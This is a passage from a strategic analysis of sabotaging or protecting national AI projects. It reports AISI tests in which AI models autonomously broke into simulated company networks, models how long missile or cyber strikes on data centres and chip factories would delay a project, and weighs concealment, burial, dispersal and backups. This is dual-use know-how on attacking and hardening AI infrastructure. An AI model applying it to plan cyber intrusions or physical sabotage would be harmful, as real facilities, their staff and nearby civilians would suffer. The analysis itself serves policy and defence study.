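These claims are hard to check because many of the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted parts of their report. Harris and Harris want a far more secure national AI project, so they have reason to emphasise weaknesses in current security. But some of the cases they cite are public, including one in which a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. The evidence is better for theft than for sabotage, and the access needed to steal files may not be enough to disable a facility.

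National security professionals told Harris and Harris how China might combine theft and sabotage. If China saw an American laboratory getting close to superintelligence, it would copy what it needed, quietly sabotage the laboratory's further work and give the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. Theft increases the motive for sabotage in this scenario, because a delay gives China time to use what it has stolen, whereas Wildeford and Delaney expected theft to reduce that motive. But sabotage could expose the access China was using to steal, so China would have reason to wait until little was left worth taking.

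### AI systems as attackers

AI systems have become much better at attacking computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability using simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The range, called The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model failed some of its ten attempts, but it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

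AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version did better within weeks. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on technology that runs industrial equipment. Of these tests, Cooling Tower is probably the closest to disabling a facility.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

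| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

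An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing to succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI was badly wrong about how long its own defences would last, so a threatener or builder relying on a year-old estimate of s could be badly wrong too.

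The tests were easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intruder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows protections and that the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were disabled.

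Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The models therefore started like an attacker who had already got partway into the network. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

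AISI nevertheless describes the results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human expert guiding the model could all improve its performance. But the minimum applies only to networks like this one, and the success rate against a well-defended organisation could be lower.

### From a simulated network to a national project

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. More importantly, all twelve attempts were against the same network, with the same setup mistake. Repeating the test a thousand times would give a very precise success rate for Zero Energy but little information about how many other networks the model could break into.

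A national AI project would also have people watching for intruders. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the tests do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British organisations by themselves. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* also reports that he thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but that this would help only if they reacted in time. A team on duty all night has a reasonable chance of reacting in time to an intruder that needs 15 hours, but a much smaller chance if the intruder needs only five.

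Defenders can use AI as well. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre describe using it to strengthen systems, detect threats and automate the response. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, notes that Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious software flaws. Attackers can exploit flaws like these, but an AI project that finds and fixes them first may close a way in that a foreign intelligence service has kept in reserve for years.

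The builder of a leading model can use it to find flaws in its own software before anyone else has access. Anyone threatening a cyberattack with older models may be at a serious disadvantage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved Zero Energy, whereas the model released in November always did. The lead may be short, since Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach this level during 2027. If both sides have similar tools, the advantage should move to areas where people can still add something, such as niche skills, insiders and operations that combine cyber and physical methods, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. A state intelligence service is likely to have more of these than a lone AI model.

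Breaking into an AI developer's systems does not by itself stop its project. In Zero Energy, the models' task was to gain administrative control of the research systems. The test did not measure whether they could then ruin a training run or how quickly the company would recover. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack that was followed by days of disruption to some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. That is serious for people who depend on benefits, but a delay of a few days would barely reduce an AI developer's six-month lead.

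The success probability, s, therefore combines several chances that the tests don't measure. Suppose a threatener has a 0.5 chance of getting into a project, a 0.6 chance of then acting before the defenders respond, a 0.5 chance of damaging enough of it and a 0.5 chance that the damage lasts long enough. The product of these is an s of 0.075. If better AI made getting in certain and changed nothing else, s would double to 0.15, still below the 0.21 threshold for an untraced cyberattack. If AI also always acted before the defenders responded, s would reach 0.25 and the attack would be worth making, even though the builder would still have a 75 per cent chance of recovering in time.

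## How long would physical strikes delay an AI project?

After a cyberattack, engineers can restore saved files and restart machines that still work. After a missile strike, they may have to buy new chips and put up a new building, so a physical attack should be more likely to cause a long delay. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful about getting such a delay than Wildeford and Delaney are.

Neither pair gives figures. A researcher whom Delaney mentored has since built a quantitative model of strikes on compute, with feedback from people who disagree about MAIM, including Khoja and Abecassis. In this model, even very large attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes within a year of when the builder would have reached superintelligence, the delay is at most three years.

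### How the model works

The modeller first sets a target that the builder must reach, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is the number of calculations a project can do, multiplied by how efficiently its software uses them. A new training method that gets the same performance from half the calculations therefore doubles a project's effective compute. The targets come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and correspond to milestones such as superintelligence.

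The modeller next forecasts how many chips each country will have. The growth rate comes from Romeo Dean's projection of the world's AI compute, and the division of each country's chips among sites comes from data by the research organisation Epoch AI. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14 per cent at the start to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, because the modeller expects the United States to cut off some of the imports, smuggling and remote access that China relies on.

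Software also improves, and it improves faster when chips are plentiful, because researchers can run more experiments and use AI systems to help design them. Losing chips therefore reduces the builder's compute and slows its software progress. The modeller then removes some of the compute, runs the forecast again and counts how much later the builder reaches the target.

### Data centres and chip factories

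The smallest attack would hit a few dozen sites and destroy 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing compute. It would hardly change when the builder reaches the target, because the stock of chips is growing so fast that most of the compute the builder will eventually use does not exist yet.

An attacker could instead strike the factories that make the most advanced AI chips or package them with their memory. There are no more than ten of these. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years, and the longest delay in this scenario is nearly ten times the longest from striking data centres. But the delay shrinks as the project advances, because a builder that already has its chips doesn't need the factories.

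A much simpler calculation with invented figures shows the same pattern. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, the stock would double every year without strikes, and damaged factories stay at a tenth of their planned output. The table gives the delay in years for projects that need 100, 200 or 800 units, leaving out software.

| What the attacker destroys | Needs 100 (already installed) | Needs 200 | Needs 800 |
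|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing compute | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 90% of future chip production | 0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Both, and 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

In the first row, the builder loses 90 units but adds 100 in the following year, so it recovers in about eleven months. If it needed 800 units, losing 90 would delay it by only two months. In the second row, by contrast, attacking both targets leaves the builder with a tenth of what it would have had at every date, and it needs 3.3 doublings to make up the loss. Similarly, in the full model, combining the two attacks adds little to the longest possible delay but keeps the attack effective for longer.

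Software progress shortens all of these delays. If better methods also doubled effective compute every year, the 3.3 years in the third row would fall to 1.7. The delay would shrink less if the chip shortage slowed the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the value of a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years, a rough estimate made for another purpose but about the same length of time.

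In the most severe scenario, shown in the last row, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the builder's compute and then 90 per cent of whatever new compute comes online each month. This works far better than any single attack, because few chips leave the factories and most of those never get used. It also means bombing a great power every month, with little prospect of negotiating an end to the fighting.

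### Handing the remaining chips to one project

The builder can use existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. Most of a country's AI compute serves customers or belongs to companies other than the leader, and a government could take it over. In the model, the state gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading company, which uses all of it for research and development. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories.

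Suppose the leading company has 20 of the country's 100 units of compute. It spends 37 per cent of them on serving customers, as the modeller assumes, which leaves 12.6 for research. An attack destroys 90 of the country's units, and the government gives the company's project nine of the remaining ten for research. The project has lost less than a third of its research compute. If the attack had destroyed only half the country's units and the government had given the project the same share of the rest, the project would have 45 units, more than three times as many as before. On these figures, the attacker must destroy 86 per cent of the country's compute to leave the project no better off.

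The modeller calls weak strikes "involuntary industrial policy" because they can end up helping the project they target. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down, but frighten the US government into giving its best laboratory more compute than it would ever have had otherwise.

Pooling would be harder than the model implies. The surviving chips would be of different types and in buildings far apart, so a training run that needs them to work closely together could not use all of them well. Companies that had paid for the compute would lose it, and so would hospitals and banks that had come to depend on it. But governments under attack do take powers of this kind. In late August 2026, Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian state take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, according to The Record's *Russian data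 centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. Using such powers to speed up an AI project would go beyond the decree's security purpose.

A state might also pool its compute before anyone attacks. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that China will build clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the Americans. If a state has already pooled its compute, an attacker has fewer sites to hit and the state has less compute elsewhere to pool after a strike, so the strike would delay it for longer.

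### The problem of striking early

An attack on chip factories is most effective years before the project is finished, when the builder has few chips and there are fewer data centres to hit. But at that stage there is little evidence that the project will lead to superintelligence. By the time powerful models provide that evidence, the builder has installed most of the chips it needs.

Suppose stopping the project is worth 1,000 to the threatener if it would otherwise produce superintelligence, and nothing if it wouldn't. A missile strike on a great power again has a K of 80 and an F of 20. Early on, the threatener's leaders see a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence, so B is 100 and the attack threshold is 0.83. Later they see a 90 per cent chance, so B is 900 and the threshold is 0.11. If s falls from 0.7 to 0.2 in the meantime, the leaders will reject an early attack that would probably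 work and later order one that will probably fail.

The modeller thinks China would consider missile strikes only if it knew, perhaps from spies, that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence. It would also have to believe that the Americans could and would use superintelligence to disempower it, and judge the risk of a world war or a nuclear exchange low enough to accept. China can hardly meet the first condition until the project is nearly complete.

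Time gained by a strike may also be worth less than the same amount of time gained peacefully. A state that bombs its rival's data centres shows that it is dangerous, so the rival has less reason to treat it generously if the rival eventually wins. The time could also be worth less to an attacker that wanted it for AI safety work, because the builder would probably move the project under military control and focus on capabilities that could defeat the next attack. Both effects lower B in the threshold, even when the strike does all the damage the planners hoped for.

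### Different odds for the United States and China

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has ten times as much AI compute as China, a ratio close to the one in the model. If China destroyed 90 per cent of American compute and lost none of its own, the two countries would have equal amounts, and the United States would then add new chips much faster. If the United States instead destroyed 90 per cent of China's compute, it would have a hundred times as much as China.

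China would also find the attack itself harder. It would have to hit more sites, most of them on another continent, with forces much less able to fight far from home. The modeller calls such an attack almost infeasible. The United States would have fewer targets and more ways to reach them, but it would still be bombing a nuclear-armed country.

Another problem with attacking the factories is that the two countries share some of them. Taiwan's TSMC mainly supplies American companies, but some of its chips reach China legally or through smugglers. If China destroyed TSMC's factories, it would slow its own project as well as the American one, and an American counterstrike could leave it further behind than before. The United States has even less reason to destroy them, because TSMC is its main supplier.

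A third nuclear power with no AI industry would not have this problem. The modeller suggests that its leaders might threaten both countries' projects to negotiate while they still had some influence. They would lose little if the global chip supply collapsed, but they would have to hit data centres in two superpowers and risk retaliation from both.

### Data centres under attack in 2026

When advocates of MAIM first proposed threatening data centres, they had no documented military attack on a commercial one from which to estimate repair times. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones attacked three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf, hitting two in the United Arab Emirates directly and landing close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial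 data centres in a military operation.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out the fires. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that within days AWS warned customers that recovery would be "prolonged". In April the company lost a second group of data centres in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline.

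In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that work on the other two zones was continuing. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, at least eight months after the region went offline.

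AWS advised customers to move their work elsewhere after the first attack, and most had done so before Bahrain went down completely, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Much of the work done at these sites has therefore recovered far faster than the sites themselves.

The war between Russia and Ukraine offers more cases, although many of the claims come from the two sides' armed forces or arms makers. Russia has attacked Ukrainian data centres since September. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* describes a 23 September strike that destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Only about one in twenty customers felt the effects, because MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

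On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a site belonging to Datagroup, a Ukrainian telecommunications company. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that the company considers it impossible to restore. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have also hit a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December, but CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) had no information about the damage.

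Ukraine has struck back at Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. In October its drones reached the company's biggest data centre, a 63-megawatt campus in the Kaluga region. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports a claim by Fire Point, the drones' manufacturer, that they disabled several of the campus's modules. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports a later hit on a site in Vladimir.

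These attacks are the closest so far to strikes on an AI project. Mint's *Decoded* notes that the three Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, and that Western export controls make such equipment hard for Russia to replace. The long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain. Ukraine was retaliating for attacks on its own data centres, so even these strikes were not meant to stop a country from building advanced AI.

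The cases fit the model fairly well. Cheap drones can disable a large data centre for months, and the owner can often carry on elsewhere. But a company's website needs little computing power, and a cloud provider can usually find room for it. A leading AI developer may need tens of thousands of chips working together, and few other sites could take over a training run of that size at short notice. An AI project that lost its main site would probably recover more slowly than MiroHost's customers did, unless it had large reserves.

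### Which assumptions matter most

The short delays depend above all on the builder continuing to add chips on schedule. The modeller assumes that it does, with the government paying for whatever private investors will not, but acknowledges that real strikes would scare off investors and insurers. In the simple example above, if fear of further attacks halved construction after a strike on 90 per cent of existing compute, a project that needed 200 units would lose fifteen months instead of six.

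The evidence from the Gulf attacks is mixed. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that the strikes may have been meant partly to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) expected a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz to slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably not to derail the growth of compute. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure for 2026, so Bahrain has not stayed offline for lack of money. A company deterred from building in the Gulf can build in Ohio instead, but it would have fewer alternatives if Ohio were also under attack.

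The three-year limit on the delay from late attacks holds only if AI systems speed up AI research so much that better software methods soon make up for missing chips. If progress needs more hardware, strikes would delay the builder for longer. The threatener would also have less to fear from a small lead, which looks dangerous because of the same acceleration.

The model covers only compute, not the other things an attacker could destroy. Mint points out that damage to a data centre's electricity or cooling can stop it even if the servers are intact. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists the electrical and water projects behind data centres among the likely targets of a hostile campaign that includes propaganda to stir up local opposition to them. One strike on a substation might shut down several sites, which would make the attack easier than the count of several dozen targets suggests. The delay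 could be short, though, if the chips survived and the builder found another source of power.

The model also leaves out researchers, which makes its delays too short. An attacker that killed leading engineers, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists, would slow both the rebuilding and the software progress that is supposed to compensate for lost chips. Even without deaths, some staff might refuse to work at a site that had become a military target.

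Some weapons may miss, however, which would shorten the delay. The modeller measures each attack by the share of compute it destroys, however many missiles that takes. Suppose a country's compute is spread equally over 40 sites and the attacker needs to destroy at least 36 of them. If each site has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed, the attacker can expect to destroy 32, and its chance of reaching 36 is only about 8 per cent. If each site's chance of being destroyed is 95 per cent, the attacker's chance of reaching 36 is also 95 per cent. A planner who is slightly too confident about single strikes could therefore be badly wrong about the whole attack. Sending several missiles at each site would improve the odds but make the attack much harder to pass off as limited.

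## How can a state hide or harden an AI project?

A builder can make an attacker's job harder by hiding its sites, burying them, defending them, spreading the work among several, or keeping enough in reserve to start again. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, points out that a builder pays for most of these measures up front, whether or not anyone attacks. The more it hopes to gain by finishing first, the more it will resent any protection that slows the work.

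### What gives a large site away

Concealment can help the builder in two ways. If the threatener never learns of the project, it will not attack it. If it knows of the project but not where every part is, it may attack and miss something important, which lowers s.

The biggest AI data centres are very hard to hide. The largest in operation in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking was Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, at about 946 megawatts. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and fifteen times the capacity of the Yandex campus that Ukrainian drones reached in October.

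The power has to come through high-voltage lines or from on-site generators, which need their own fuel supply. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which the site must release through fans, cooling towers or a river. Infrared satellites can detect the warm roofs and water, and ordinary satellites can detect the many months of construction. The chips can also be traced, because a site of this size holds about 630,000 of them, if each uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, and no more than ten factories make or package the most advanced kind.

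An undeclared site therefore has to be much smaller. The builder could divide 946 megawatts among fifteen campuses the size of Yandex's, each looking like an ordinary commercial data centre. But each extra site adds suppliers and staff who know about it. If each site's purpose has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one will, and one leaked list of deliveries might expose the other sites. Iran kept the exact location of its fourth enrichment plant from inspectors, but centrifuges need far less power than a large AI project.

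### Secret work in a known building

A state can leave a building in plain view and hide what happens inside it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies. This "distinguishability" depends on a technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. For example, warships look different from cargo ships, and in the 1970s both superpowers buried their military missiles in silos but launched civilian rockets from above ground.

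AI projects offer few such clues. A company can use the same chips in the same building to answer customers' questions or train a new model, and can switch between the two without moving anything. Suppose the threatener knows that one of ten similar data centres houses the project, but not which one. If it strikes four, and destroys whatever it strikes with probability 0.9, s is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, which is below the 0.42 threshold of the first case. Striking five raises s to 0.45. But if hitting a fifth building full of civilian work adds 10 to K, the threshold rises to 0.50, and the attack is still not worth making.

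This disguise turns all ten data centres into possible targets, including nine that have nothing to do with the project. Their owners and customers may not have agreed to the risk, or even know about it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because private companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicise them. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they also warn that a state could use this visible commercial activity to hide military work.

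Software advances are easier to hide than buildings. A method that gets the same result from a tenth of the compute would let a 946-megawatt project run on about 95 megawatts. A threatener that judged progress by counting chips would underestimate the project's effective compute by a factor of ten. To keep the method secret, the project would have to restrict it to a few people who cannot discuss it with most of their colleagues, and it could still leak if one of them took a job elsewhere.

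Such secrecy makes it less likely that the threatener acts in time, but it does less to lower s. Once the threatener finds and destroys the chips, the project stops, however good its software is. But the builder recovers faster if it needs only a tenth as many replacement chips.

### Going underground

Burying a site protects it even after the threatener has found it. Iran's deepest tunnels may have kept its enriched uranium out of reach of American bombs, but a data centre would need far more space, power and cooling than a stock of uranium.

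Hendrycks and colleagues claim that putting a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They give no source for either figure. They also list cooling, retrofitting and sabotage during construction among the difficulties.

If a surface site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. This estimate is plausible. Dinorwig, a hydroelectric station of about 1,700 megawatts inside a Welsh mountain, took ten years to build, from 1974 to 1984. It is only one case, and a hydroelectric station differs from a data center, but it shows how long a large underground power project can take even when it isn't under attack.

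The estimate of several hundred billion dollars is harder to accept if it covers only digging. Dinorwig cost a few hundred million pounds at the time. Inflation, thicker rock cover and far more cooling would all add to that, but they are unlikely to raise it so far. Most of the money would have to go on chips, which the builder would buy anyway, or on a site much larger than today's. Some companies already run data centres in disused mines, such as Lefdal in Norway, which takes its cooling water from a fjord. These are much smaller than Colossus 2, and a mine chosen for cheap cooling may not withstand a bomb designed to penetrate rock.

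I think the delay is therefore a stronger objection to burial than the cost. If a country's compute doubles every year, as in the earlier example, a bunker large enough for 10 per cent of today's compute would hold only about 0.2 per cent of the total after six years. Even if the bunker were finished in three years, it would hold little more than 1 per cent. The builder would need to plan the bunker for the project it expected to have years later, when it might not know which chips it would use or how much cooling they would need.

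Progress in training across distant sites could weaken this objection, because the builder could prepare several small bunkers or old mines instead of one enormous cavern. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models in more than one data centre. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method in which eight groups of machines trained a language model together while exchanging data 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. Those models were tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how well the largest projects could be split up. Running many copies of a finished model is much easier to divide among sites than training, since each copy can work separately. An intelligence recursion that relied on thousands of AI researchers might therefore be easier to spread across bunkers than the training run that produced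 them.

Burying a data center may do more to shorten the delay from an attack than to prevent the interruption. Power lines and cooling equipment remain exposed on the surface, but a builder that loses them has to replace only cables and pumps, and keeps its hundreds of thousands of chips. If repairs take two months and the threatener needed a six-month delay, the attack has failed.

### Defences, copies and spares

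After the attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urged governments to treat data centres as critical infrastructure, disperse them geographically and stop relying on cybersecurity alone. Air defence is an obvious addition. If a missile that gets through destroys a data centre with probability 0.9, and the defences stop half of all missiles, one missile has a 0.45 chance of destroying the site and four have a combined chance of about 0.91. The attacker can therefore make up for the defences by firing four missiles instead of one. That may be affordable with cheap drones, but a larger attack is more likely to look like the start of a war, which raises K.

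A state could also place likely targets near civilians, which Mueller mentions as a way to make retaliation more believable. This would save the state money on hardening but endanger the people nearby. It would leave s unchanged and raise K, because killing civilians makes escalation more likely.

He also observes that "hardening" means very different things for a data centre facing missiles, software facing hackers, and an employee who might be bribed or targeted by assassins. To guard against hackers, the builder can disconnect its training machines from the internet, limit who may change the code and watch for unusual activity. These measures lower s by making each stage of an attack less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, where four such chances multiplied to 0.075, halving any one of them would halve s. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, which can be serious in a fast-moving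 project because engineers who wait a day for permission to run each experiment will run fewer of them.

Backup copies of a model are much cheaper. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one disk. The builder could keep copies in ten vaults with no network connection, and an attacker would have to reach all ten to erase the model. Amazon customers who had stored data only in Bahrain were unable to recover it.

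Keeping more copies, however, raises the risk of theft. If each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of ten is 18 per cent. A stored copy is also useless until the builder has enough chips to run it.

Spare chips address that problem but cost more. In the earlier example, an attack that destroyed 90 of a country's 100 units of compute delayed a project needing all 100 by about eleven months. A reserve of 30 units in a separate warehouse would cut the delay to about eight months, if the builder had somewhere with power and cooling to install them. The builder would have to leave those units idle until the attack, and they would lose value as newer chips came out. Spare transformers and cooling equipment may be a better investment, since they cost less and age more slowly.

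### Three sites instead of one

Dispersal combines concealment and hardening, because the threatener has to find and destroy several sites. Suppose it knows that the project exists, identifies each site with probability 0.8, and destroys each identified site with probability 0.9. For a single site, s is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, well above the illustrative threshold of 0.42.

If the builder has three sites, any one of which can finish the work alone, the threatener must find and destroy all three. If the outcomes at the three sites are independent, s is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.37, and the attack is no longer worth making. Two sites would not be enough, since s would still be about 0.52.

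The example holds only if each site can finish the work alone, which means buying nearly everything three times. A builder that instead divides its existing chips among three sites may make its project easier to delay. Suppose six months of work remain. One surviving site would need eighteen months to finish, a delay of a year, while two would need nine months, a delay of three months. A threatener that wants a six-month delay therefore has to destroy only two of the three sites, and its chance of doing that is about 0.81, higher than its chance of destroying the single site.

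The assumption that sites fail independently is just as important. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, separate data centres meant to take over from one another after a fire or power cut. Fires in different buildings are nearly independent, but an enemy who hits one building is much more likely to hit the next. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the backup arrangement failed in March 2026 because the Iranian attacks damaged several sites at once. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

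Detection can fail in the same way. Suppose a spy has a 0.6 chance of handing over the full list of sites, and without the list the threatener has a 0.5 chance of finding each site. The chance of finding any particular site is still 0.8, but with three sites s is now 0.47. The table compares this with other assumptions.

| Number of sites | Independent | Spy may hand over the full list | Threatener finds all sites or none | All sites survive or fall together |
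|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

If the threatener finds all the sites or none, the builder needs seven to bring s below 0.42. In the last column, a single weakness exposes every site, so extra sites waste money.

AI projects have several weaknesses that could work like this. Their sites may all run the same software or depend on the Chinese-made components that worry Harris and Harris. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, warns that a shortage of copper, transformer steel or photonic parts (which carry data as light) would slow both commercial computing and the Pentagon's networks, because they use the same power equipment and servers. A builder recovering from an attack would face such a shortage at every site.

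An AI project can be attacked in many ways, so Mueller concludes that protection may be worth little if it leaves some weak points for the attacker to choose. A builder with three sites might lower s to 0.37 for a missile strike but leave it at 0.30 for a cyberattack on software common to all three. The threshold for an untraced cyberattack was only 0.21, so the threatener would choose a cyberattack instead of a missile strike.

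Sites in other countries could share fewer weaknesses, and Mueller lists redundancy among allies as a protective measure. An attack on one would also involve another government. But the builder would depend on that government for power, permits and protection, and Amazon's experience in the Gulf shows that a foreign site can be easier to hit than one at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recommends asking which assets and kinds of work can safely go where, before today's investments become dependencies that are very hard to undo. For example, a builder might keep backup models with a close ally and put only its customer services in the Gulf.

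### Protection the rival doesn't know about

Lowering s discourages an attack only if the threatener knows that s is low, but explaining how the protection works may help the threatener get around it.

Comparing the builder's costs and gains shows how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that finishing the project is worth 100 and that each complete site costs 10. The threatener attacks whenever it believes s is above 0.42, and the builder faces no punishment beyond losing the project.

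| What the builder does | True s | What the threatener believes | Does it attack? | Builder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds one site | 0.72 | 0.72 | Yes | 18 |
| Builds three and keeps two secret | 0.37 | 0.72 | Yes | 33 |
| Reveals that there are three, without making them easier to find | 0.37 | 0.37 | No | 70 |
| Reveals so much that the chance of finding each rises to 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Yes | 7.5 |

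Successful disclosure more than doubles what the builder gains from its extra sites, but careless disclosure leaves it worse off than if it had built only one site. The margin for error is small, because with three sites, s passes the threshold once the chance of finding each site rises from 0.80 to about 0.83.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe how secret military capabilities can lose their value when revealed, as cyber weapons do. In the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring then told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the advantage.

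Announcing the extra sites without proof runs into the credibility problem Fearon described, because a builder with only one site would also claim to have three.

In their later article *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that states can have good reason to reveal secret capabilities, contrary to the common view. In a long peacetime competition, a state that reveals a capability may gain more by impressing its rival than it loses in fighting power. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it.

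Two cases from their earlier essay illustrate the extremes. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The programme was irreplaceable and the Soviets could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. In 1983 they exposed Soviet lies about the shooting down of a Korean airliner by revealing that they had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio. The Americans had other ways to gather such intelligence, and changing the radio procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

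By these standards, a builder can safely reveal that it has backup copies of its model, because it can make more and knowing that copies exist hardly helps anyone find them. The location of a secret site fails both tests, because the builder may have no substitute for the site and the threatener already has missiles. Burial is somewhere in between. Satellites will detect the digging anyway, and knowing a tunnel's depth does not give the threatener a bomb that can reach it, although it does show what kind of bomb to develop.

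Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, that a state can both reveal and conceal a weapon by showing what it does and hiding the technical details. The Americans seem to have done this with stealth technology in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that it worked while feeding them false information about how it worked. By 1988 the CIA had still seen no Soviet system able to counter stealth aircraft.

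An AI builder could show its resilience in a similar way by publicly shutting down its main site and restoring its services at another site within days. A builder without a backup could not do that, so the demonstration would be more convincing than an announcement. It would work best for services that outsiders use. A rival cannot see whether a secret training run has resumed, and might suspect that the builder had prepared an easy task for the demonstration. Unusual power use elsewhere could also reveal the backup site.

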